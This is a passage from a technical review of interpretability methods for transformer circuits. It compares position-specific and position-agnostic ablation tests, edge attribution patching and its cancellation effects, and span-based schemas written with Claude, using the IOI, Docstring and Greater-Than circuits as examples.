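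The additive model also leaves out dependencies between components. Suppose an edge adds 3 at END, but only if the same edge is intact at S2, and an edge outside the circuit adds 2. The full model's logit difference is then 5. A circuit that includes the edge at END but omits it at S2 recovers none of this, while the position-agnostic circuit recovers 3, or 60%. Omitting one position can therefore reduce a position-specific score to zero even when the circuit includes every important component. In the IOI circuit, the name mover heads at END depend in this way on the signal that other heads write at S2.

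### The Docstring circuit

The Docstring task uses a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. A typical prompt begins with a Python function definition whose arguments include "file, run, client". The documentation below it has one line for "file", one for "run", and a third that stops after the word "param". The model should continue with "client", the next argument in the definition.

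The circuit matches the "run" in the documentation with the "run" in the definition, then finds the argument that follows. Its discoverers traced this process position by position. Some heads move information about "run" through the following comma to "client", and two heads in the last layer copy "client" to the final position.

The discoverers' own, less specific test left the circuit's heads intact at every position and replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from a corrupted prompt. With eight heads intact, the model chose the right argument in 42% of cases. Adding three more raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%. Random guessing among the arguments would give 17%.

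Miller and colleagues describe this test inconsistently. Their survey lists it as restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, but their appendix describes ablating everything outside the circuit, which matches the account given by the circuit's discoverers. The test did not check the positions under either description.

When Miller and colleagues included the positions, the score dropped sharply in both the node and the edge versions. They infer that the circuit's components do significant computation at positions the discoverers did not list. In the additive model, b is large and positive. The dependence between positions may matter even more here, since the last two heads rely on information from earlier heads to determine which argument to copy.

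The inference is plausible, but the position lists in AutoCircuit's *Docstring official* allow another explanation. The circuit's discoverers had not stated a position for every head, so the library's developer had to choose the missing ones. For the three heads added to improve performance, the node version keeps every position from the first relevant argument to the end of the prompt. This favors the circuit, because it can only preserve more of what those heads compute.

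The node version is too strict elsewhere. Head 1.4 does different jobs at different positions, but the node version keeps it only at the comma after "run" in the definition. The discoverers had also found the head important at the final "param", where it brings in information about the "run" in the documentation, so ablating its output there removes part of the published explanation. If the published node results used this list, some of the drop comes from an error in transcribing the circuit and is not evidence about unlisted positions.

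The edge version does keep head 1.4's output at the final position, and one of the discoverers reviewed its positions and considered them reasonable, so its drop is better evidence for Miller and colleagues' conclusion. But some choices in this version are also uncertain. One of its 24 edges has an empty list of positions, so the position-agnostic circuit includes that edge at every position and the position-specific circuit includes it at none. The developer left the list empty because the relevant token is a comma, which seems to be the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Under resample ablation, replacing an unchanged comma makes no difference at that position, but the edge might still matter at others.

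The node and edge versions also differ in their heads, since only the node version includes the three extra heads that raised the discoverers' score to 58%. Comparing a node score with an edge score therefore changes the circuit as well as the method. Comparing each version with and without its positions avoids this problem, and this comparison showed the drop in both cases.

The replacement value also had a large effect. Edge ablation gave a significantly higher score with averages than with values from a corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues suggest that the discoverers would have trusted their circuit less if they had tested its edges with resample ablation, and perhaps more if they had used mean ablation.

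### Should the test match the claim?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit specified as edges needs an edge test, and one specified at particular positions needs a test at those positions. The argument for this rule is mostly logical. If a researcher claims that head 9.9 matters at END, a test that leaves the head intact at all 14 positions measures a larger circuit, which can perform better or worse than the claimed one.

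Some experimental evidence supports matching tests to claims in general. Conmy and colleagues evaluated three search algorithms on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. They defined the correct edges as those needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, and two of them ranked nodes instead of edges. The algorithms did not fully recover the correct circuits. Miller and colleagues adapted those two algorithms to rank edges and redefined the correct edges as those needed under resample ablation. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly. The experiment did not vary how positions were treated, so it supports the rule about positions only by analogy.

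In an online discussion of the work, one reader objected that positions should not be a separate choice, arguing that the difference between all positions and specific positions is part of a broader question about which set of prompts serves as the reference. The authors replied that specifying positions means stating where each edge in the circuit exists. Their reply is right by definition. The reference prompts determine the replacement values, while the circuit's positions determine which activations receive them, and an experimenter can change one without the other.

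The objection still partly holds in practice. A position-specific test can check a claim about a position only if the clean and replacement activations differ there. Under resample ablation, they are the same at the first seven positions of the Greater-Than prompts. Two researchers who used the same list of positions but different corrupted prompts would therefore test different parts of the list.

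The same reader argued that a sufficiently clear question always has a correct type of ablation, such as zero ablation for finding out how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The authors agreed, since they had also concluded that the ablation helps to define the task. Another comment was that the effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged, and that an average over ordinary web text, for example, would behave much like zero ablation. The authors agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

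Miller and colleagues were reluctant to treat mean ablation as just a way to save compute over resample ablation. Replacing an activation takes about the same compute either way, and a value from one corrupted prompt can push the model toward a particular wrong answer. The Sports Players circuit in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, shows how strong this effect can be. The task is to identify whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, so guessing gives 33%. In both tests, Miller and colleagues ablated edges and respected the circuit's specified positions. With resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. Mean ablation gave a very different result. The circuit's discoverers were trying to locate where the model recalls facts and did not claim to have the whole mechanism, so the 0% result does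 not refute them.

A circuit's score can vary widely between tests that respect the positions. The IOI circuit scored 87% in the original node test and about 150% in Miller and colleagues' edge test, both of which respected them. Variengien, one of the researchers who found the circuit, later tried a stricter method called causal scrubbing, which separates the routes through the model and replaces the activations on any route that the hypothesis leaves out. He kept the circuit's heads separate by query, key, value and position, and allowed information to pass through all MLP blocks. The circuit recovered 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 points over 100 prompts. A second version, which restricted the routes through the MLP blocks, recovered 22%.

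Variengien attributes the gap between 50% and 87% to two differences. He used values from other prompts instead of averages, and he tested paths instead of nodes. In the original test, the name mover heads at END received the correct output of the induction heads at S2, although the circuit includes no direct connection between them. Causal scrubbing removes that connection. He concluded that the explanation was weaker than the 87% suggested, but that the result was not low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

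The rule about positions is still worth following because it makes the score measure the circuit that the researcher described, but it doesn't determine which of several valid tests to prefer. It also requires a complete list of positions. If a reader has to guess where a head acts, they may end up testing their guess, as the Docstring code shows. Apart from those found by methods such as that of Haklay and colleagues, most automatically discovered circuits don't specify positions. Their contents also vary with the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports many different IOI circuits from the same model.

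When a circuit is published with positions, testing it both with and without them is more informative than either test alone. The position-specific test checks the published claim, and the position-agnostic test shows how much the result changes when the same connections are allowed at every position. If the circuit passes only when its positions are ignored, as Docstring nearly does, the researchers may have found the right heads but given an incomplete account of where they act. If it fails both tests, adding positions for the same heads will not fix it.

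## Scoring edges at each position or summing over positions

Most automatic methods leave token positions out of a circuit because they give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. They first compute a score for the edge at every position, then add these scores. A researcher can skip the addition without running the model again, but this changes the ranking of the edges.

### The attribution formula

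The exact way to measure an edge's importance is to ablate that edge alone and record the change in the metric. Every edge needs its own run of the model, so even the position-agnostic graph of GPT-2 small would need 32,491 runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge from component u to component v is

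g(u,v) = Σ [ z′(u,t) − z(u,t) ] · ∇M(v,t)

where the sum runs over all token positions t. Here z and z′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, so the bracket contains the change that ablation would make at position t. M is the metric, usually the logit difference. The gradient ∇M(v,t) gives the rate at which M changes with each number in v's input at position t. The dot multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. If ablation changed a two-number output by (1, −2) and the gradient were (3, 0.5), the estimated effect at that position would be 3 − 1 = 2.

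One backward pass is enough because v's input is a sum of earlier outputs. A small change in any of those outputs affects M exactly as the same change in v's input would, so all the edges into v share one gradient.

Dropping the sum gives the position-specific score:

g(u,v,t) = [ z′(u,t) − z(u,t) ] · ∇M(v,t)

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* describes standard EAP as summing over positions and over the numbers in each vector, then averaging over prompts. Summing over positions is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, applies the same kind of formula to whole components and also sums over positions.

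EAP treats the model as linear near the clean prompt, and in a linear model the effects of separate changes add up. Summing an edge's scores over positions therefore estimates the effect of ablating the edge at all positions together, which is the only way to ablate a position-agnostic edge.

A score's sign shows the direction of the effect. In the IOI circuit, Syed and colleagues found mostly negative scores for edges from the name mover heads, since ablating them lowers the logit difference, and mostly positive scores for edges from the negative name mover heads. They rank edges by absolute value, so a circuit can include both kinds. The method fails if M is the KL divergence from the full model's output, because that divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so every gradient there is zero.

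### Scoring cross-position edges

The formula applies only when u and v are at the same position. Haklay and colleagues score cross-position edges differently in their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP). For a head's output at position t, they replace one value, key or query with its corrupted version, recompute the output, and take the dot product of the change in output with the gradient at the head's output.

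The head in the earlier example gives positions 1, 2 and 3 attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If one unit of attention to these positions contributes 5, 1 and 0 to the metric, according to the gradient, the head contributes 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.3. The table gives the scores of three edges, assuming that the corrupted value at position 1 contributes 2 per unit of attention instead of 5, that the corrupted key lowers the unnormalised weight on position 1 from 6 to 1, and that the corrupted query lowers it from 6 to 4.

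| Ablated edge | Attention weights | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.3 | |
| Value from position 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.5 | −1.8 |
| Key from position 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.6 | −1.7 |
| Query at position 3, for the key at position 1 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 | 2.875 | −0.425 |

Recomputing the output matters most for keys and queries, because the softmax is highly nonlinear. If a head gives one position a weight of 0.99 and ablation lowers that position's attention score by 10, the weight falls below 0.01, but the gradient at 0.99 predicts a fall of only about 0.1. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) had already used such recomputation to score nodes at particular positions. It replaces a query and recomputes its attention to all keys at once, and it sums a key's effects over all the positions that attend to it. Haklay and colleagues keep each pair of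 positions separate.

The recomputation doesn't help with every edge that affects attention. When an S-inhibition head writes into the query of head 9.9 at END, both components are at the same position, so the ordinary formula applies and the estimate still relies on the gradient through the softmax.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, uses PEAP because a judge has to compare passages that are far apart in the prompt. The paper subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one, the reverse of the order used here, so an edge that supports the behaviour gets a positive score. Anyone comparing signed scores from different papers has to check the order of subtraction first.

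### Cancellation and overestimation

Suppose three edges have these scores at the four positions of a short prompt:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ranking the edges by signed sum gives the order B, C, A, while ranking them by largest absolute value gives A, C, B. Edge A has the strongest effect at any single position, but it comes last in the signed ranking because its effects at positions 1 and 2 nearly cancel. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation and point out that it can make a search miss important edges. Edge B comes first in the signed ranking even though it has no large effect at any position. They call this overestimation and argue that it leads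 to circuits with many edges that matter little at most of the positions where the circuit includes them.

They measured both effects on IOI in GPT-2 small. For each, they ranked the edges in two ways, took the top 1%, 5% or 10% of each ranking, and calculated the share of edges that appeared in one list but not the other. The reference ranking used the sum of absolute values over all positions and prompts, so scores could not cancel. To measure cancellation, they compared it with a ranking that sums the signed scores within each prompt before taking the absolute value. To measure overestimation, they compared it with a ranking that uses only the largest absolute value in each prompt. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three subsets of the data to see how much the lists change with the choice of prompts alone.

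| Effect | Edges compared | Lists differ by | Control | Rank correlation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Cancellation | Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Cancellation | Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |
| Overestimation | Top 1% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 0.772 | 0.984 |
| Overestimation | Top 5% | 14.6% | 2.1% | 0.811 | 0.993 |
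| Overestimation | Top 10% | 12.4% | 2.2% | 0.864 | 0.993 |

All the differences from the control are statistically significant. If the ranking covered the position-agnostic graph, the top 1% is about 325 edges. Cancellation replaces about 56 of these, leaving about five in six on the list, while a change of prompts replaces about 13. Both effects are largest among the highest-ranked edges, which are the most likely to enter a small circuit.

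The two percentages can't be added together, because both effects can apply to the same edge. Standard EAP uses the signed sum, but the test for overestimation compares two rankings based on absolute values. Haklay and colleagues did not report how far the signed ranking differs from the ranking by largest absolute value, even though B comes first in one of these rankings and last in the other.

Scoring each position separately doesn't prevent every kind of cancellation. An edge may raise the metric on one prompt and lower it on another, so Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over prompts. Within a single prompt, a component's direct effect on the output can also oppose its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect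 effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues repeat the calculation once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and average the absolute results.

### A check on five Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated position-specific scores for a different purpose. They investigated whether language models use different circuits to copy rare and common tokens. Their prompts have the form "A B C D … A B C", where the correct next token is "D", and the tokens come from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. Their circuits were position-agnostic, so they could have missed cases where a model uses the same edge at different positions for different bands.

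To look for such cases, they scored every edge at every position in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With five sets of prompts and three random draws of each, this made 75 runs. They used EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs. Summing each edge's scores over positions reproduced their earlier position-agnostic scores almost exactly, which confirms that a position-agnostic score is the sum of the position-specific ones.

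Attribution mass is the total of the absolute scores over all edges and positions. Depending on the model, 64–74% of it was at the prediction position, which is the last in the prompt. Summing the signed scores over positions cancelled 7–13% of the mass.

They also compared how each shared edge's attribution was spread over the five positions where the clean and corrupted prompts differed, for pairs of circuits. On a scale where 1 means an identical spread, the average similarity was between 0.981 and 0.995 for circuits from the same frequency band, and between 0.978 and 0.990 for circuits from different bands. The difference is statistically significant in all five models but small, equivalent to moving one or two percent of an edge's attribution from one position to another.

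The 7–13% figure for Pythia is a share of the total score, whereas the 17.1% figure for IOI is a share of the edges on a list, so the lower percentage doesn't imply a milder effect. In the example with edges A, B and C, the absolute scores add up to 32 and the signed sums to 14, so 56% of the total absolute score cancels. If we add a fourth edge that scores 1,000 at a single position, the share that cancels drops to 18 out of 1,032, or less than 2%. Summing over positions still moves A from second place to last, so the top two edges change from the new edge and A to the new edge and B, and the lists differ by 50%. Conversely, if every edge lost exactly half of its absolute score, half of the total would cancel but the ranking would stay the same.

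The experiments also differed in how much cancellation was possible. In the copying task, only five positions can have nonzero scores, and most of the mass is at one of them. In the Mary and John prompt, the corrupted version changes the first name, so 13 of the 14 positions can have nonzero scores. The Pythia graph also has only one input per head, so an edge's opposite effects through the query and the value cancel within a position's score. The 7–13% doesn't include this cancellation.

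Bayat Makou and colleagues list several limits of their study. They scored edges at each position but did not search for position-specific circuits or test whether such circuits transfer between frequency bands. They therefore found a small structural difference, which is not evidence that the bands need different computations. For the three larger models, they also computed the scores from more prompts than the original circuit search used. Finally, the comparison can't separate a change in which edges a circuit uses from a change in the positions where it uses them, because isolating the edges requires summed scores, which are subject to cancellation.

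EAP-IG also performed poorly on this task, which is another reason for caution. In the four larger models, circuits made from its top-ranked edges recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, whereas ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Some of this gap may come from how the circuits were assembled, since the highest-scoring edges don't necessarily connect to one another.

### Is overestimation an error?

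Edge B has a total effect of 8 and edge C has a total effect of 5. If a researcher must keep or remove each edge at all positions together, B is the better one to keep, and the signed sum ranks the two correctly. The signed sum also correctly ranks any edge with many small effects. An edge that scores 2 at each of 50 positions has a total effect of 100, but a ranking by largest absolute value would put it below C.

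The answer changes when each position counts as a separate edge. Keeping B everywhere then uses four edges with an effect of 2 each, while keeping C at position 1 uses one edge with an effect of 5. With a limit of four edges, keeping B at all four positions preserves an effect of 8, while keeping C at position 1 and B at any three positions preserves 11. Overestimation is therefore an error about the value of each position-specific edge, and ranking B first is correct in a position-agnostic search.

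Whether cancellation matters also depends on the research question. Ablating edge A at all positions changes the metric by only 1, so a position-agnostic circuit can leave it out and lose little faithfulness. Ablating it only at position 1 changes the metric by 10, which an opposing effect of 9 elsewhere mostly cancels. A researcher who wants to explain the model's computation would want to know about both effects. A researcher who only wants a small circuit with the right output could drop both, but should not drop just one, because that would change the metric by 9 or 10.

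This reasoning assumes that effects add up, which may fail for edge A. Its two effects cancel while the rest of the model is intact. Once the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, the effect at position 2 may shrink or disappear and no longer fully cancel the effect at position 1. Researchers can't detect this risk from the signed sum, because an edge with effects of 10 and −9 gets the same score as an edge with a single effect of 1. They can at least use position-specific scores to identify the edges at risk.

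### How accurate the scores are

Both of Haklay and colleagues' comparisons are between attribution scores, which are estimates and can be far from the true effects. Syed and colleagues compared their scores with exact ablations on the Docstring task and found only a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. On average, EAP's estimates were about twice the true effects. EAP still recovered manually identified circuits about as well as ACDC or better, which suggests that a rough ranking can be useful even when the individual scores are wrong.

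Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for whole components in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. For GPT-2 small it was 18% on IOI and 44% on Greater-Than, although they corrupted the Greater-Than prompts with a random token instead of the usual "01".

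Head 4.11, the previous token head in the IOI example, was one of the components that attribution missed. It had the seventh-largest true effect in GPT-2 small but ranked 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinearity in the layers after the component rather than in the component itself. This limits what PEAP can gain by recomputing a head's attention, because PEAP still estimates the effect of everything after the head's output linearly. A five-step correction for the curvature of the whole network reduced the IOI error in GPT-2 small from 18% to 3%.

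More prompts might not fix the problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the same components tend to have similar errors on every prompt of a task, and that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example. Three subsets of the data can therefore produce nearly identical rankings that all contain the same errors, so the 3.9% control figure in the IOI comparison shows that the ranking is stable but not that it is correct.

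Zhang and colleagues also found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They did not test whether this holds across token positions. If it does, the errors would add up in the sum over positions and could account for much of the high rank of an edge like B, which has small scores at every position.

Exact ablation can settle cases where summed and position-specific scores disagree. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution scores to decide which components to test first, then measuring the effects of the top candidates directly. To apply this to the IOI comparison, the researcher would need to check only the edges that appear on one top-1% list but not the other, about 56 from each. They would ablate each edge first at all positions together, then at the position where its score is largest.

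## Matching positions across prompts of different lengths

Researchers want a circuit to explain a behaviour on a whole dataset, so they average each edge's attribution scores over hundreds of prompts. This is simple for position-agnostic scores, because each edge has one score per prompt. Position-specific scores are separate for each numbered position, so averaging the scores at position 8 makes sense only if position 8 has the same role in every prompt.

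In the Greater-Than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", replacing "war" with "Black Plague" moves every later token one position to the right if "Black" and "Plague" are one token each. The digits "41" move from position 8 to position 9, which holds "to" in the original prompt. If an edge scores −4 at those digits in both prompts and zero everywhere else, averaging by position number gives −2 at position 8 and −2 at position 9. The edge then appears to have two weak effects instead of one strong one.

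A clean prompt must also align with its own corrupted version. The attribution formula subtracts their activations at the same position, so the two versions need equal lengths even if the researcher later sums over positions. The corrupted prompts in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) preserve token length for this reason, as do those in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. But equal lengths within each pair don't align one pair with another, and the judge study drops positions when it compares circuits from different tasks. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which pools several phrasings of the same fact, also sums each feature's scores over positions before combining prompts.

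Researchers who want to keep the positions can write every prompt from one template, name a few positions by their roles, or divide the whole prompt into spans.

### One fixed template

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated all their prompts from the template "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". They drew the nouns from a pool of 120 and excluded start years that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, such as 1700. They excluded these years so that the model could complete each year in its usual form, but the exclusion also gives every start year two tokens. According to Haklay and colleagues, the nouns also have equal token lengths, so researchers can average scores position by position.

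This alignment depends on the tokeniser. Llama-3-8B splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. The Greater-Than prompts end with a two-digit token, which presumably never preceded another two-digit token in the model's training data, and the model's accuracy on them was 0%. Haklay and colleagues therefore used the task only with GPT-2 small. A circuit found with one template may also apply only to that sentence form.

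### A few named positions

The IOI prompts come from 15 templates of different lengths, but each prompt has the five single-token roles that Wang and colleagues named IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and END. A researcher can find each role's position in every prompt and average the scores by role.

This works for both orders of the names. In ABBA prompts, such as the Mary and John example, the indirect object comes first. In BABA prompts, which begin "When John and Mary went", it comes second, and S1+1 is "and" instead of "went". In both orders, all the circuit's attention connections run from an earlier role to a later one.

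The disadvantage is that researchers must know in advance which positions matter. Nine of the 14 tokens in the Mary and John prompt have no role, so a search restricted to the five roles could not find an edge at "store". The Docstring circuit scores lower when its positions are included, which suggests that important computation can happen at positions the researchers did not list.

### Schemas

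Haklay and colleagues extend this idea to the whole prompt. Their schema is an ordered list of spans, where a span is a run of consecutive tokens with a common role. The spans must cover every token and appear in the same order in every prompt, but their lengths can vary. A schema for the start of the two Greater-Than prompts could have three spans:

| Span | "The war lasted" | "The Black Plague lasted" |
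|---|---|---|
| Article | Position 1 | Position 1 |
| Event | Position 2 | Positions 2 and 3 |
| Verb | Position 3 | Position 4 |

The method builds a graph with one position per span. Each edge e in this graph stands for a set of token-level edges in each prompt x, written f(e,x). If e connects component u in one span to component v in another, the set contains every edge from u at a token in the first span to v at a token in the second. The score of e is

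g(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ over prompts x in D of [ Σ over edges e′ in f(e,x) of g(e′,x) ]

where D is the dataset and g(e′,x) is the token-level score. The method therefore adds scores within spans and averages the totals over prompts.

Suppose one head carries information from Event to Verb through a span-level value edge. In the "war" prompt, this edge stands for a single edge, from position 2 to position 3. In the "Black Plague" prompt, it stands for two edges, from positions 2 and 3 to position 4. If the single edge scores −4 and the two edges score −1 and −5, the totals for the prompts are −4 and −6, and the span-level edge scores their average, −5. A within-position edge at Event also stands for one edge in the first prompt and two in the second.

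The circuit search runs on the span-level graph. It starts from the output node at the final position and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. Finally, it removes any node that has no path from the input.

To test the circuit, Haklay and colleagues convert it back to token-level edges in each prompt. If the circuit includes the value edge from Event to Verb, they keep the single edge in the "war" prompt and both edges in the "Black Plague" prompt, and ablate the edges outside the circuit. The model always runs on the original tokens. The number of token-level edges in a span-level circuit varies across prompts, so they report the average.

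### How finely to divide the prompt

A schema is a compromise between position-specific and position-agnostic edges. The schema that Haklay and colleagues wrote by hand for ABBA prompts divides the 14-token example into nine spans. Seven spans contain one token each, and the other two are "to the store," (four tokens, including the comma) and "gave a drink" (three tokens). A search must keep or remove a within-position edge at all four tokens of "to the store," together. It must also keep or remove, as a group, the 12 value edges through which a head could move information from those four tokens to the three in "gave a drink".

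The edge-count formula for GPT-2 small gives the number of separate decisions for each division of this prompt:

| Division of the 14 tokens | Edges to keep or remove |
|---|---|
| One span per token | 500,234 |
| Nine spans, as in the hand-written schema | 311,859 |
| One span for the whole prompt | 32,923 |

With a single span covering the whole prompt, the search makes one decision about each of the 32,491 position-agnostic edges. The remaining 432 are the value, key and query edges inside the 144 heads, which a position-agnostic circuit always keeps. The decisions are therefore tied across positions almost exactly as they are in the position-agnostic graph.

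Cancellation and overestimation can also recur within a span, because the method adds the scores there. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, reduces the harm from cancellation by adding scores over positions only after it has selected features. Haklay and colleagues add the scores within each span before the search, so an edge whose effects cancel there may never enter the circuit.

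Activations can change from one token to the next even within a short span that has an obvious role. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chooses between short-term and long-term options. The four tokens between the user's message and the model's answer would make a natural span, but the activations for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the first token and were clearly separate by the fourth. A schema that grouped these tokens could not show where the change happened.

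The two name orders in IOI present a similar problem. Because attention runs only from earlier to later tokens, a head can carry information from "Mary" to "John" in an ABBA prompt but not in a BABA prompt. The two orders therefore need separate schemas, and Haklay and colleagues treat them as separate datasets. They note that one schema could cover both orders by putting IO and S1 in the same span, but that this would mix the signals from the two names.

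A span of consecutive tokens that contains both names must also contain the "and" between them. Suppose a name mover head's value edge to END scores −3 from "Mary" and +1 from "John", because copying "John" works against the right answer. The merged edge scores −2, and a circuit that includes it lets the head read both names. Merging the names also doesn't fully align ABBA and BABA prompts. Previous token head 4.11 carries information from "John" to the next token, which is "went" (outside the span) in an ABBA prompt and "and" (inside the span) in a BABA prompt. The same mechanism would therefore appear as two span-level edges, each scoring zero on half of an evenly mixed dataset.

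### Writing schemas by hand or with a language model

For their hand-written schemas, Haklay and colleagues extended the IOI roles to cover the whole prompt, gave each token in Greater-Than its own span, and adapted the Winobias creators' division of their sentences. Writing schemas by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the model, so they also automated the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not apply schemas reliably enough.

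Claude first writes three schemas, each from a different sample of five prompts, and then combines them into one. It tries the combined schema on all 15 prompts, with up to three attempts per prompt and an explanation of any error. If the schema fails on 20% or more of the prompts, the process starts again. Once a schema passes, Claude applies it to each prompt in the dataset separately.

Claude is given only the text, which doesn't show how much each token matters to the model under study. In a second version of the process, Haklay and colleagues add a saliency mask, which marks the tokens with the most influence on the metric. They multiply each token's embedding (its initial vector) by the gradient of the metric, take the length of the result, and convert these lengths into shares with a softmax. The mask marks a token if its share exceeds 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. For lengths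 of 0.1, 2, 0.1 and 1, the shares are 0.09, 0.60, 0.09 and 0.22, so the mask marks only the second token, the only one with a share above 0.25.

Claude's instructions are to give a token role its own span if the mask marks that role in many prompts. In the five IOI prompts printed with the instructions, the mask marks all three name positions every time, but marks the "and" between the names only twice. It never marks the final "to", where the model makes its prediction, so a separate rule gives the last token its own span.

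Haklay and colleagues use two measures, validity and correctness, to check how well Claude applies a schema. An application is valid if it uses all the spans in the right order and assigns every token to exactly one span. Empty spans count as valid, although the process accepts them only after several failed attempts. Correctness is the average share of spans that match a human's application of the same schema. The table gives the validity of all three runs of the process, along with the published correctness.

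| Model and prompts | Validity without mask | Correctness without mask | Validity with mask | Correctness with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI ABBA | 48.1%, 92.4%, 88.8% | 88.3% | 88.5%, 98.7%, 65.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI BABA | 87.2%, 55.1%, 98.0% | 91.7% | 98.4%, 87.5%, 93.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 98.8%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI ABBA | 99.9%, 96.7%, 99.8% | 96.0% | 95.1%, 88.1%, 92.9% | 96.3% |
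| Llama-3-8B, IOI BABA | 96.1%, 62.6%, 77.9% | 81.5% | 98.2%, 96.9%, 95.4% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias I | 98.5%, 96.0%, 77.6% | 89.0% | 96.5%, 71.4%, 95.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias II | 76.6%, 99.9%, 93.5% | 97.9% | 58.7%, 98.2%, 93.5% | 95.4% |

Haklay and colleagues accept a run if at least 90% of its applications are valid. By that standard, 14 of the 42 runs failed, although every row has at least one success for each method. Anyone using the process should therefore expect to run it more than once.

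It is not entirely clear which runs produced the main results. Haklay and colleagues write that they chose the run with the highest validity, but in the caption to their list of runs, they identify the first run as the one in the main paper. For ABBA prompts on GPT-2 small without a mask, the first run had a validity of only 48.1%, well below their threshold. The validity in their main table is 92.4%, which matches the second run.

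The mask raised correctness for three sets of prompts, lowered it for three and made no difference for Greater-Than. The mask could still be useful, because correctness measures how well Claude applies a schema, not whether the schema suits the model. A schema with one span for the whole prompt would score 100% on both checks.

Without the mask, Claude put all four digits of the Greater-Than start year in one span. With the mask, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the hand-written schema does. Both versions scored 100% for validity and correctness in the main table, but the circuits from the four-digit span were less faithful at small sizes.

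One possible reason is that the corrupted prompts change only the last two digits. A circuit that needs a within-position edge at "41" must also include it at "17", which uses two edges for the effect of one. This waste matters most when the circuit can have only a few edges.

Claude may also have known these tasks already, since researchers had published the IOI and Greater-Than circuits before it was trained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that explain the components of known circuits, found that agreement with human explanations can hide problems. According to its abstract, such systems may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. The study did not test schemas. An unfamiliar task would better test whether Claude can find a useful division on its own.

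### Limits of the method

The fixed order of spans restricts which prompts a researcher can pool. In Winobias, the right answer can be the first or the second profession in the sentence, so Haklay and colleagues separate the two cases. They also separate prompts by pronoun and by whether the right answer fits the gender stereotype, which produces eight datasets from 33 pairs of templates. The order of spans would vary far more in a collection of ordinary sentences.

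There is also no standard schema for a task, and Haklay and colleagues know of no general principles for choosing one. A schema that works for one model may not suit another. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, schemas written by Claude led to slightly more faithful circuits than the hand-written one, perhaps because the hand-written roles came from research on GPT-2 small.

The automated process discards prompts with invalid applications, up to 10% of the dataset in an accepted run. Each method therefore searches for its circuit on a slightly different set of prompts, but Haklay and colleagues test all the circuits on the prompts that every run could use, about 90% of the total. If Claude fails mainly on unusual sentences, the remaining prompts will be more uniform than the original dataset. Valid but incorrect applications mix scores from tokens with different roles. They stay in the dataset because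 finding them would require a human to check the prompts.

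## Size and faithfulness of circuits found each way

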